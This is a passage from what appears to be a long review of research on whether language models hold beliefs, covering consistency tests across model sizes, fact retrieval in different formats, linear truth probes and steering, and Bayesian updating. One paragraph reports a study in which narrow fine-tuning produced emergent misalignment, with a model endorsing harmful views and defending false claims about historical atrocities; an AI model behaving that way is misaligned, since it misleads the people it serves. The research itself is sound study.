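where σ turns log odds back into a probability. H is the entropy of the most probable words, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability among them. Adding H multiplies the odds by e^H, which is roughly the number of words that are serious candidates. If a word has a raw probability of 0.05 and there are about 20 serious candidates, q is about 0.51. If there are only 4, it is about 0.17.

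The second step compares the result with chance. An implication fails only if its premise is true and its conclusion false, so if the two are treated as independent,

probability that the implication holds = 1 − q₁(1 − q₂).

With both probabilities at 0.5, this comes to 0.75. The score is therefore

(probability that the implication holds − 0.75) / 0.25,

which is 1 for perfect satisfaction and 0 for chance. A model passes an example if its score is above 0.

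One of the paper's examples begins "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of". The smallest Gemma-3 model gave "flea" a calibrated probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, for a score of 0.94. The largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, for a score of −2.21. The largest model seems to have learned what *Ctenocephalides felis* is, and it fails the test because it gives the more informative word a higher probability.

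The choice of calibration formula does not seem to explain the reversal. Richardson and colleagues tried two other versions of H, and the pass rate in Gemma-3 still fell, from 82% to 52% with one and from 84% to 57% with the other. The formula also can't change which of the two words ranks higher, because both continue the same sentence and so get the same correction. The broader word ranked higher in 65% of examples for the smallest model but only 30% for the largest.

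A more serious worry is that the two words compete for probability. If a model gives "flea" a raw probability of 0.8, at most 0.2 is left for "insect". Its probability is also concentrated on fewer words, so H is small and the correction compensates less. But somebody who completes the sentence with "flea" has not denied that fleas are insects. This is a version of Keeling and Street's point that the probability of a word is not a credence in a proposition.

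The score is also biased because an implication holds automatically when its premise is false. A small model can pass by giving "flea" a low probability, without understanding insects. Richardson and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which both true statements had to hold and the chance level was 0.25. On this version, the decline disappeared in Gemma-3, whose pass rates stayed between 40% and 43%, and in Qwen3, which began at 52% and ended at 53%. It remained in Llama-3, where the rate fell from 61% to 44%.

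The reversal therefore reflects a real difference in how larger models distribute probability over words, but it is weak evidence that they are less coherent. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall. A better test of belief would be to ask a model separately whether *Ctenocephalides felis* is a flea and whether it is an insect, so that the two answers did not compete.

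The results for negation are harder to explain away. A model passes if it accepts a word in exactly one of two sentences, such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog". All 12 models passed only 16% to 23% of the examples, and size made almost no difference. For mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "reptile", the pass rate rose from 58% to 66% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but fell from 64% to 60% in Llama-3. Results for locations, such as whether Paris is in France or Germany, depended so much on the calibration that they support no conclusion about size. The largest Gemma-3 model passed 24% of these examples with the standard formula and 59% with another.

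### Logically equivalent questions

Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so their poor results on negation might not carry over to finished chatbots. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) directly asked several such chatbots logical questions. Their benchmark has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is wet whenever it rains and that it is raining now. Its reformulations include "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?", which should also get a "yes", and "Is the ground not wet?", which should get a "no".

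GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. If the reformulations had been as easy as the base questions and the errors independent, the figure would have been about 95% (0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95). Most of the errors came from particular reformulations. The model answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of cases, compared with 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive, which replaces "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P".

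When Gu and Chen had the model reason at length before answering, it got all five questions right in 85.4% of families, up from 60.3%, although its accuracy on base questions dropped slightly, to 96.0%. The increase looks large partly because the score is all-or-nothing. If errors were independent, raising single-answer accuracy from about 90% to 97% would produce it.

Reasoning did not help every model. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both with and without it, because large gains and losses cancelled out. With reasoning, its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to nearly half of the "all" and "some" questions, and was wrong each time. It is odd to call all of this inconsistency, because a model that wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to all five questions in a family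 would fail the test even though its answers would be completely consistent.

Gu and Chen give no model sizes, so their results can't show how consistency changes with scale. They show that nearly perfect accuracy on single questions can coexist with many failures on equivalent ones. How much these failures count against belief depends on how the question is reworded. For example, one test question puts three negations in front of the claim that cats are mammals, so the right answer is "no". Plenty of people who firmly believe the claim would get this question wrong.

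### The same fact in different formats

A model that has stored a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked, at least once it has learned to answer questions of that type. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Of these, 100 came from the main phase of training, 2 from the middle phases and 3 from the phase that turns the model into a chatbot.

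The test covered 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and the instruments that musicians play. Each fact appeared in six formats:

- completing a sentence;
- filling in a blank;
- answering an open question;
- choosing the correct answer from four options;
- choosing the incorrect answer from two options;
- judging whether a statement is true.

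Each format had ten wordings. A model counted as reliably retrieving a fact if the probability it gave to the first token of the correct answer, adjusted for the format's chance level and averaged over the wordings, was above 0.6.

Let E(f, t) be the first checkpoint that reliably retrieves fact f in format t, and let E(t) be the first that retrieves at least 25% of all the facts in that format. If every format draws on the same stored fact, then

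E(f, t) ≤ max(minₛ≠ₜ E(f, s), E(t)).

The minimum is the first checkpoint that retrieves the fact in any other format s. Suppose a model can complete "The capital of France is" from checkpoint 20 onwards, and reaches the 25% mark for multiple-choice questions at checkpoint 35. The prediction is that it can pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 35. If it can do so only from checkpoint 50, or never, the prediction is wrong.

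Elhelo and colleagues excluded pairs of a fact and a format that couldn't test the prediction, for instance because the fact first appeared in that format. They also excluded failures where the model had meanwhile lost the fact in the other formats or its competence in the new format. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, the fact failed to appear when predicted. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

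| Retrieval threshold | Failures in the 7B model | Failures in the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50.9% | 44.7% |
| 0.6 | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| 0.8 | 49.2% | 33.5% |

The smaller model's result hardly changes with the threshold, but the larger model does slightly worse than the smaller one at 0.6 and much better at 0.8, where only about two-thirds as many pairs were testable. These figures therefore don't show whether larger models share facts between formats more reliably.

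The rule for competence may explain some of the failures. Suppose a model already knows every fact in one format and gradually gets better at multiple-choice questions. At the checkpoint where it first passes the 25% mark, up to 75% of the facts will still be below the threshold in the new format. These all count as failures, even if most of them pass at the next checkpoint. A defender of the test could reply that a shared store should make all known facts available at about the same time. But a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.58 has nearly passed, and it is counted the same way as a model that has no idea.

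Elhelo and colleagues also ran a test that needs no threshold. If retrieval depended only on how well the model knows a fact and how good it is at a format, the log-probability of the correct answer should be a sum of the two:

log p(f, t) = a constant + (effect of the fact) + (effect of the format).

At every checkpoint of the 7B model, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the effects of fact and format simply add up. The part of the log-probability that depends on the particular combination of fact and format grew during training and explained 23% of the variance at the end. Some of this may come from using a log-probability scale. A very well-known fact has a log-probability close to the maximum in every format, so the two effects cannot simply add up there. Still, the test provides no evidence that the formats converge during training.

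Failures were much more common when a model could only recognise a fact than when it could produce it. If the model could produce the fact by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question, the fact also appeared in other formats as predicted in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the formats. If it could only recognise the fact by choosing an option or judging a statement, the range was 3% to 42%. These figures exclude cases where the new format was judging a statement, for which both rates were higher. Success on a multiple-choice question is therefore a poor guide to what else a model can do with a fact.

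The researchers also searched four other models for small sets of internal components that a model needs for one fact in one format, and found such sets. For facts about official languages in one model, switching off a set cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29% to 89%, and accuracy elsewhere by no more than 8%. The search was designed to find sets with this property, so finding them does not show that a model stores each fact separately for every format. Step-by-step reasoning restored much of the lost accuracy, apparently by drawing on components that serve other formats. This may partly explain why reasoning made the Qwen 3 models steadier.

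### Recognising a fact before producing it

The difference between recognising and producing a fact also shows up when a model learns something new. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned models of two sizes from each of four families on ten differently worded statements of each fact. The training data contained no questions about the facts. After each pass through the statements, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one.

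All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. For a time, verification was well above chance while production was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and faster in the larger models, though it never closed in one model with 3.8 billion parameters. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off.

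This can be reconciled with Elhelo and colleagues' observation that the ability to judge statements emerges late in training, because the two teams measured different things. The Olmo model had to learn the format itself during its main training, and it learned to complete sentences sooner than to judge them. Davidson and colleagues' models could already answer both kinds of question, so only the facts were new to them. A model can be slow to learn how to judge statements and, once it has learned, need less exposure to recognise a new fact than to produce it. Both results also suggest that recognising a fact takes less knowledge of it than producing it does.

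A checkpoint that can confirm the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari but can't name it resembles Schwitzgebel's man who is gradually forgetting his neighbour's name. At least for a dispositionalist, it is a plausible borderline case of belief. If models also learn to confirm ordinary facts before they can state them, many checkpoints in a training run will be in this position for at least one fact.

### What a few sizes can show

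Davidson and colleagues have only two sizes per family, so they can say which model learned faster but not what the curve looks like between them. With four or six sizes, we can infer a little more. The Gemma-3 models' pass rate on forward implication fell by about 15, 14 and 6 percentage points from one size to the next. If the rate never rises with size, no single drop can be larger than about 15 points, so the whole 35-point decline can't have happened at one size. A drop of 15 points could still have happened at one size between 270 million and 1 billion parameters. If the rate can also rise, there might be larger jumps between the measured sizes that cancel out.

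The Qwen 3 measurements are too sparse to show whether consistency improves gradually or suddenly with scale. Without reasoning, the average mismatch rate falls in several steps. With reasoning, 8 of the 9 points of improvement come between the two smallest models, which would fit a sudden change at, say, 1 billion parameters as well as a steep but smooth decline. Each model has the same parameters with and without reasoning, so the shape of the curve depends partly on how people use the models.

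Small differences between neighbouring sizes also mean little. Each model answered only about 140 of the MATH-500 questions, so a mismatch rate of 6% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The slight increase from 14 to 32 billion parameters on that test is well within this margin. Each size was trained only once, and another random seed might have given a somewhat different curve.

Checkpoints offer far better resolution. If the 100 checkpoints from Olmo 3's main training phase are evenly spaced, they are roughly 60 billion tokens apart. But the co-emergence test records only when each fact first passes the threshold. A fact whose probability rises gradually over 30 checkpoints can pass 0.6 at the same checkpoint as one whose probability jumps between two, and the test would record both the same way. To find out whether consistency itself develops gradually, researchers would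 have to track each fact's probability in all six formats before and after it passes the threshold.

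## When do representations of the world and of truth appear?

Representationalists about belief want to know what is going on inside a model, which consistent answers don't show. Linear probes can read the location of a city or the year of a song from the activations of fairly small models, and more accurately from larger ones. Signals that separate true statements from false ones also become more general with size, and in one Pythia model they strengthened over much of training. It is harder to say whether these signals amount to beliefs, because a probe can detect information the model never uses, or a property that usually accompanies truth.

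### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements about cities from false ones. She writes several hundred statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and labels each one as true or false. She runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. Each statement now corresponds to a list of d numbers, h₁ to h_d, where d is often several thousand. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

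score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

Researchers fit the probe's weights on one part of the data so that true statements score high and false ones score low, leaving the model's own parameters fixed. They then test the probe on statements held out of the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred labels perfectly without finding anything that carries over to new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if it leads from false statements towards true ones.

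A common measure of a probe's success is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every false statement scoring above every true one. The AUC needs no cutoff between "true" and "false" scores, so it avoids one way a measure can create a jump.

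### Place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through three models from Meta's Llama-2 family. Because latitude and longitude are quantities, their probes were regressions. If A contains the activations and Y the true coordinates, the weights W minimise

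‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term discourages large weights. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of historical figures' deaths, works of entertainment and news headlines. The table gives R² on held-out items, which is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains.

| Llama-2 model | World | New York City | Historical figures | Headlines |
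|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.564 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.645 |
| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.746 |

Most of the probes' improvement on the world map must have come below 7 billion parameters, while their accuracy on New York was still improving at 70 billion. Representations of geography therefore don't all appear at one model size, because probes can locate well-known places in smaller models than they need for obscure ones. In six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the probes also became more accurate with size. They did much worse than in Llama-2, probably because Pythia was trained on less than a sixth as much text.

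A probe could score highly even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe itself could learn where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own was, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates. They suggested using training checkpoints to find out whether separate facts about countries turn into a map suddenly or gradually.

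Even an excellent map would leave open a question about belief. A probe for latitude shows that the model has information about where Bern is, but it doesn't show whether anything in the model marks the statement "Bern is in Austria" as false.

### Truth in larger models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a marker in the same three Llama-2 models. They used simple statements, some of them negated, about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They first plotted the models' activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

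The plots for number comparisons changed with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" was the opposite of the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction. Probes trained on one kind of statement also worked better on other kinds in the two larger models. There, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words.

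Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features and large ones more abstract properties, perhaps including truth. Models in between may represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China. Three sizes are too few to show whether the change was sudden, but the angle between two directions can change continuously, so they could go from opposite to aligned gradually. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. If the same rotation occurred along a series of models, those near the right angle would be good candidates for borderline cases of "has a single representation of truth".

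### Why tracking truth improves predictions

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that representing truth helps a model trained only to predict text, because false statements cluster. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

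In 2,913 annotated news articles, events labelled "certainly false" clustered within articles. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were labelled this way. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.090% of pairs, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random. The evidence is indirect because the labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as false.

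To study the effect in isolation, they invented a language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. "France Paris Italy Rome" would be an example. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are K possible attributes, a model that ignores the first pair should give the correct attribute of the second subject the probability

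ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

A model that knows whether the text is truthful can do better, by giving "Rome" a probability of 1 in truthful texts and 1/K in the others. When K is large, this lowers the average loss on the last token by about

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

With natural logarithms, the saving is 0.69 when half the texts are truthful and 0.056 when 99% are. Tracking truth helps most when truth and falsehood are equally common, though it still helps a little when falsehoods are rare.

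"Truth" in this language means only that an attribute usually follows its subject. If most texts paired Bern with Austria, the model would learn to treat that pairing as true. The signal therefore tracks agreement with the training text. This doesn't rule out belief, since people also acquire false beliefs from what others tell them.

### How one layer separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues show how a network with a single attention layer can do this. During training, the network learns to respond to "France" by adding a signal for the attribute "Paris" and subtracting one for the subject "France". It learns to respond to "Paris" by adding the signal for the subject "France" and subtracting the one for the attribute "Paris". These signals cancel after a true pair such as "France Paris", but not after "France Madrid", because "Madrid" adds a signal for the subject "Spain" and subtracts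 one for the attribute "Madrid".

In symbols, let x be the subject and y the attribute that follows it, and let g(x) be the correct attribute for x. The vector e_x stands for the subject x, and u_y for the attribute y. The pair then contributes

−α₁e_x + α₂e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁u_g(x) − β₂u_y,

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y really belongs and all four coefficients are positive. If y = g(x), the two subject terms point along the same line with opposite signs, and so do the two attribute terms. The squared length of the sum is then smaller than it would be for a false pair by

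2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

A linear probe can't read a vector's length directly. But the network next normalises the vector, dividing it by its length, so components that were the same in both cases become larger after a true pair than after a false one. Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and the effects of token position cancel. The whole vector at the attribute then has a squared length of 2 after a true pair and 3 after a false one. Normalisation changes a component that marks the token's position from 1 in both cases to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can separate the two cases perfectly using this component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate them at this token without normalisation.

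The network also uses the difference to set how confident its predictions are. After "France Paris Italy", normalisation enlarges the gap between the score for "Rome" and the scores for other attributes, so the network predicts "Rome" more confidently. After "France Madrid Italy", "Rome" ties with "Paris", the attribute left over from the first pair, and the network spreads its probability more widely.

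### Memorising first, separating later

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of such a network, it learned in two phases. They used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were truthful. The network memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 updates, but it predicted them with almost complete confidence even in false texts. A probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 updates, or roughly a million examples. At about the same point, the network began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false texts.

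The delay grew with the share of truthful texts. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the texts were truthful, but not when all were. The same order of events occurred in small transformers trained on English sentences about simple facts, where every false sentence was paired with another false one.

Ravfogel and colleagues call the appearance of the truth signal abrupt, though only relative to a run of 50,000 updates. Before the signal appears, for example after 2,000 updates, the network reliably completes "France" with "Paris", yet no probe can find a general difference between its activations for true and false texts. Someone who requires only the right answers might already count this as a very simple belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state that marks statements as true or false, so on their approach the network does not yet have a belief.

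### Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, which learned from ordinary text. They gave 15 of its checkpoints sequences of four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false. Memorisation is how often the model's most probable next word correctly completed the last statement. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model was about that word after false statements than after true ones. The probe classified the surrounding context as true or false, so its AUC doesn't measure how well the model classifies a single statement. The table shows results for 11 of the checkpoints.

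| Update | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 120,000 | 0.842 | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
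| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The largest rise in AUC from one row to the next is 0.12, between updates 1,000 and 3,000. If AUC rose evenly over that interval, it rose by 0.00006 per update. The actual rise may have been less even, and testing the public checkpoint at update 2,000, which the researchers left out, would help show this.

The dip to 0.783 at update 130,000 may be noise. Ravfogel and colleagues give no margins of error, but the untrained network scored 0.383, more than 0.1 away from chance, even though it had learned nothing about the statements. With errors that large possible, a fall of 0.05 is weak evidence of a real change.

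Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases in these results, but the AUC barely lags behind memorisation. By update 5,000, both had completed about half of their total rise after update 1,000. By update 20,000, memorisation had completed about 75% and the AUC about 79%. The entropy gap fits the two-phase account better, because it kept widening late in training, when memorisation was improving only slowly. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because Pythia's training keeps introducing new facts, whereas their small networks were trained on the same facts repeatedly.

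They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, as it does in the one-layer network. Instead, the signal builds up gradually across many layers. The small network therefore shows one way a truth signal can arise, but Pythia's signal probably has a different or more complicated origin.

A longer sequence of checkpoints shows a similar early rise. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, trained probes on 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. One set distinguished true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and its accuracy increased early in the model's training and then fluctuated.

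### A jump in the features of Pythia models

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report much more sudden changes. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B. Another language model labelled each feature, for example "Newton's Laws Applications", based on exam questions that activated it. They kept the features whose labels predicted, with at most one mistake, which of ten further questions would activate them. They then counted how many of these features were active at other checkpoints and in smaller models.

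Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 updates, and more than 99% were active at the end. Between those points, the share fell by 32 percentage points from update 20,000 to 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. The change with model size was even sharper. Fewer than 5% of the features were active in the Pythia models below 200 million parameters, but about 95% were active at 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

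The method may have caused part of the jump. The features come from the finished 12-billion-parameter model, so a smaller model could represent physics well in its own way without activating them. The researchers rotated each model's activations to match those of the largest as closely as possible. One measure of the match was only 0.34 for the smallest model, and it rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, where the features also appeared. Their autoencoder also activates only the strongest of its 512 features for each question. A small change in the relative strength of two features between one model and the next can therefore switch a feature from inactive to active, much as a multiple-choice score flips when one option overtakes another.

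Gurnee and Tegmark trained a new probe for every model, which avoids the problem of matching, and they mention no jump between the same two Pythia sizes. But they studied places and dates, so the two results don't directly conflict. In any case, a feature that responds to questions about Newton's laws shows that the model recognises the topic, which it could do without having a view about which answer is right.

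### Truth or something that goes with it

A probe can classify statements correctly by detecting how likely they are to occur in text rather than whether they are true. True statements are usually more likely than false ones, and training a model to predict text encourages it to represent likelihood. This worry applies particularly to the Pythia results. Once the model has memorised some facts, it assigns low probability to a series of false statements, so a probe that detected low probability would become more accurate as the model memorised more.

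Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation in two ways. They included negated statements, for which the likely wording is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama-2 model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of texts that made no factual claims. On sets of statements where the likelier ones were more often false, these probes identified true statements less accurately than guessing. The truth probes must therefore have detected more than likelihood, but Marks and Tegmark accept that they could not distinguish truth from common belief.

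Truth directions are also less uniform than the early results suggested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In their main model, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, however, these probes called true negated statements false and false ones true, giving an AUC close to 0. A probe that had only picked up an association between Paris and France would behave the same way. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

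Probes failed on harder statements even in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used claims like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The information was present, but along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of simple factual statements also produced truth directions almost at right angles to those for the bare statements.

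These findings complicate comparisons along a training run. Suppose that a general truth signal first forms in layer 20 and moves to earlier layers as training continues. A researcher who probes only layer 12 will see it appear late, and perhaps suddenly, although it was already present in layer 20. The safest course is to probe every layer at every checkpoint and to include negated statements. Without negated statements, a high AUC may show only that the model associates cities with countries.

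### When models play a role

A model can also assert something that its internal truth signal marks as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play historical characters, including Darwin. They probed its activations on false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

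Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character in 98% of tests, but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged on one of the claims, the model defended it 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended such claims 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model endorse harmful views in general, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims on a range of subjects 56% of the time.

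The comparison is rough, because the misaligned model faced different statements. Still, the model with the larger shift in its truth signal defended its claims less often. A dispositionalist would give more weight to the defence, and a representationalist to the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for both and acknowledge that their probes might track coherence or likelihood rather than truth.

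The role-play did have more than a superficial effect, since false claims that the character would have accepted consistently scored higher than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. But the gap between a model's statements and a probe's results is large enough to matter for checkpoints. A model without chatbot training continues texts by all sorts of writers, so a false continuation may reflect the writer it is imitating.

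### Changing the signal to see what happens

Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test whether the model uses it, they fixed the value of a single neuron that correlated with dates in the smallest Llama-2 model. They then gave the model the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19". Changing the neuron's value changed which decade the model predicted.

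For truth, Marks and Tegmark used statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked the model to label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE". Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. They added a truth direction to the activations for false statements and calculated

effect = (D for false statements after the change − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

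An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model now labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A reverse experiment subtracted the direction from true statements.

The table compares two ways of finding a direction. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best classify the statements. The other method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

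| Source and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts on Spanish words, which is strong evidence that the model uses something general. Some caution is needed because a direction based on likelihood (last row) also had a considerable effect. Truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated for the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so this test is poor at telling them apart. However, the direction based on cities and their negations was more effective in all four conditions. A likelihood signal should have partly cancelled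 out of that direction, because the negated statements reverse the connection between likelihood and truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that context affects Llama3-8B in the way their hypothesis predicts. The correct answer to a question was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the model's activations made the correct answer more probable again.

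There is much less evidence of this kind from models during training. Qian and colleagues took a direction from a checkpoint halfway through training and added it to the activations of the finished chatbot. The chatbot's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73%, slightly more than with a direction from the chatbot itself, while its score on a general exam fell from 37% to 34%. The finished model evidently responds to a direction that already existed halfway through training, but the half-trained model may not yet have used it. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations of the checkpoint itself.

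The results for size are also ambiguous. Marks and Tegmark report these effects only for the two larger Llama-2 models. From the smaller of these to the larger, the effect on false statements nearly doubles when measured by logistic regression, from 0.33 to 0.61, but falls slightly when measured by the difference of averages, from 0.85 to 0.81. On this evidence, the answer to whether larger models make more use of truth depends on the method.

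## Does belief revision improve gradually?

Believers change their minds when they get new evidence, ideally by the right amount. Among language models without chatbot training, larger ones adjust their probabilities more closely in line with the evidence, but the adjustments are still too small. On other tests, larger models do better in one respect and worse in another. It is also disputed whether a model that answers differently after reading new text has revised a belief at all.

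### How far evidence should move a believer

Bayes' theorem fixes the right amount. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, its odds form is

P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) = [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] · [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The last factor is the prior odds, which hold before the evidence arrives, and the left-hand side is the posterior odds, which should hold afterwards. The factor in between, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Taking logarithms gives

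log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare being someone's favourite author. It then processes a remark to which it assigns a probability of 0.02 if the favourite is Austen and 0.01 if it is Shakespeare. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the log odds for Austen should rise by log 2, or about 0.693, which would raise Austen's probability to about 0.67. If the model raises it only to 0.57, the log odds rise by about 0.282, which is 41% of the required change.

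The required change depends only on the model's own likelihoods, so a model with implausible probabilities about Austen's readers could still pass this test if those probabilities were consistent with each other.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to base models from five families, none larger than 15 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories, such as novelists. Each category had at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening sentences for context.

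One piece of evidence about novelists is "I prefer reading social observers." To get the prior, the researchers measured the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". To get the posterior, they put the evidence in front and measured it again. For the likelihood they reversed the order, so that the sentence about Austen came first, and measured the probability of "social observers". This produced 6,460 comparisons between pairs of candidates, each with a required update and an actual one. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two:

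BCC = Corr(log likelihood ratio, change in log odds).

A correlation can be perfect even though every update is too small. If the required updates are 0.5, 1 and 2 and a model makes 41% of each, its actual updates are 0.205, 0.41 and 0.82. These lie on a straight line when plotted against the required updates, so the BCC is 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the gradient of the line, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, and how often the actual and required updates go in the same direction. The table gives their figures for a smaller and then a larger model from each family.

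| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
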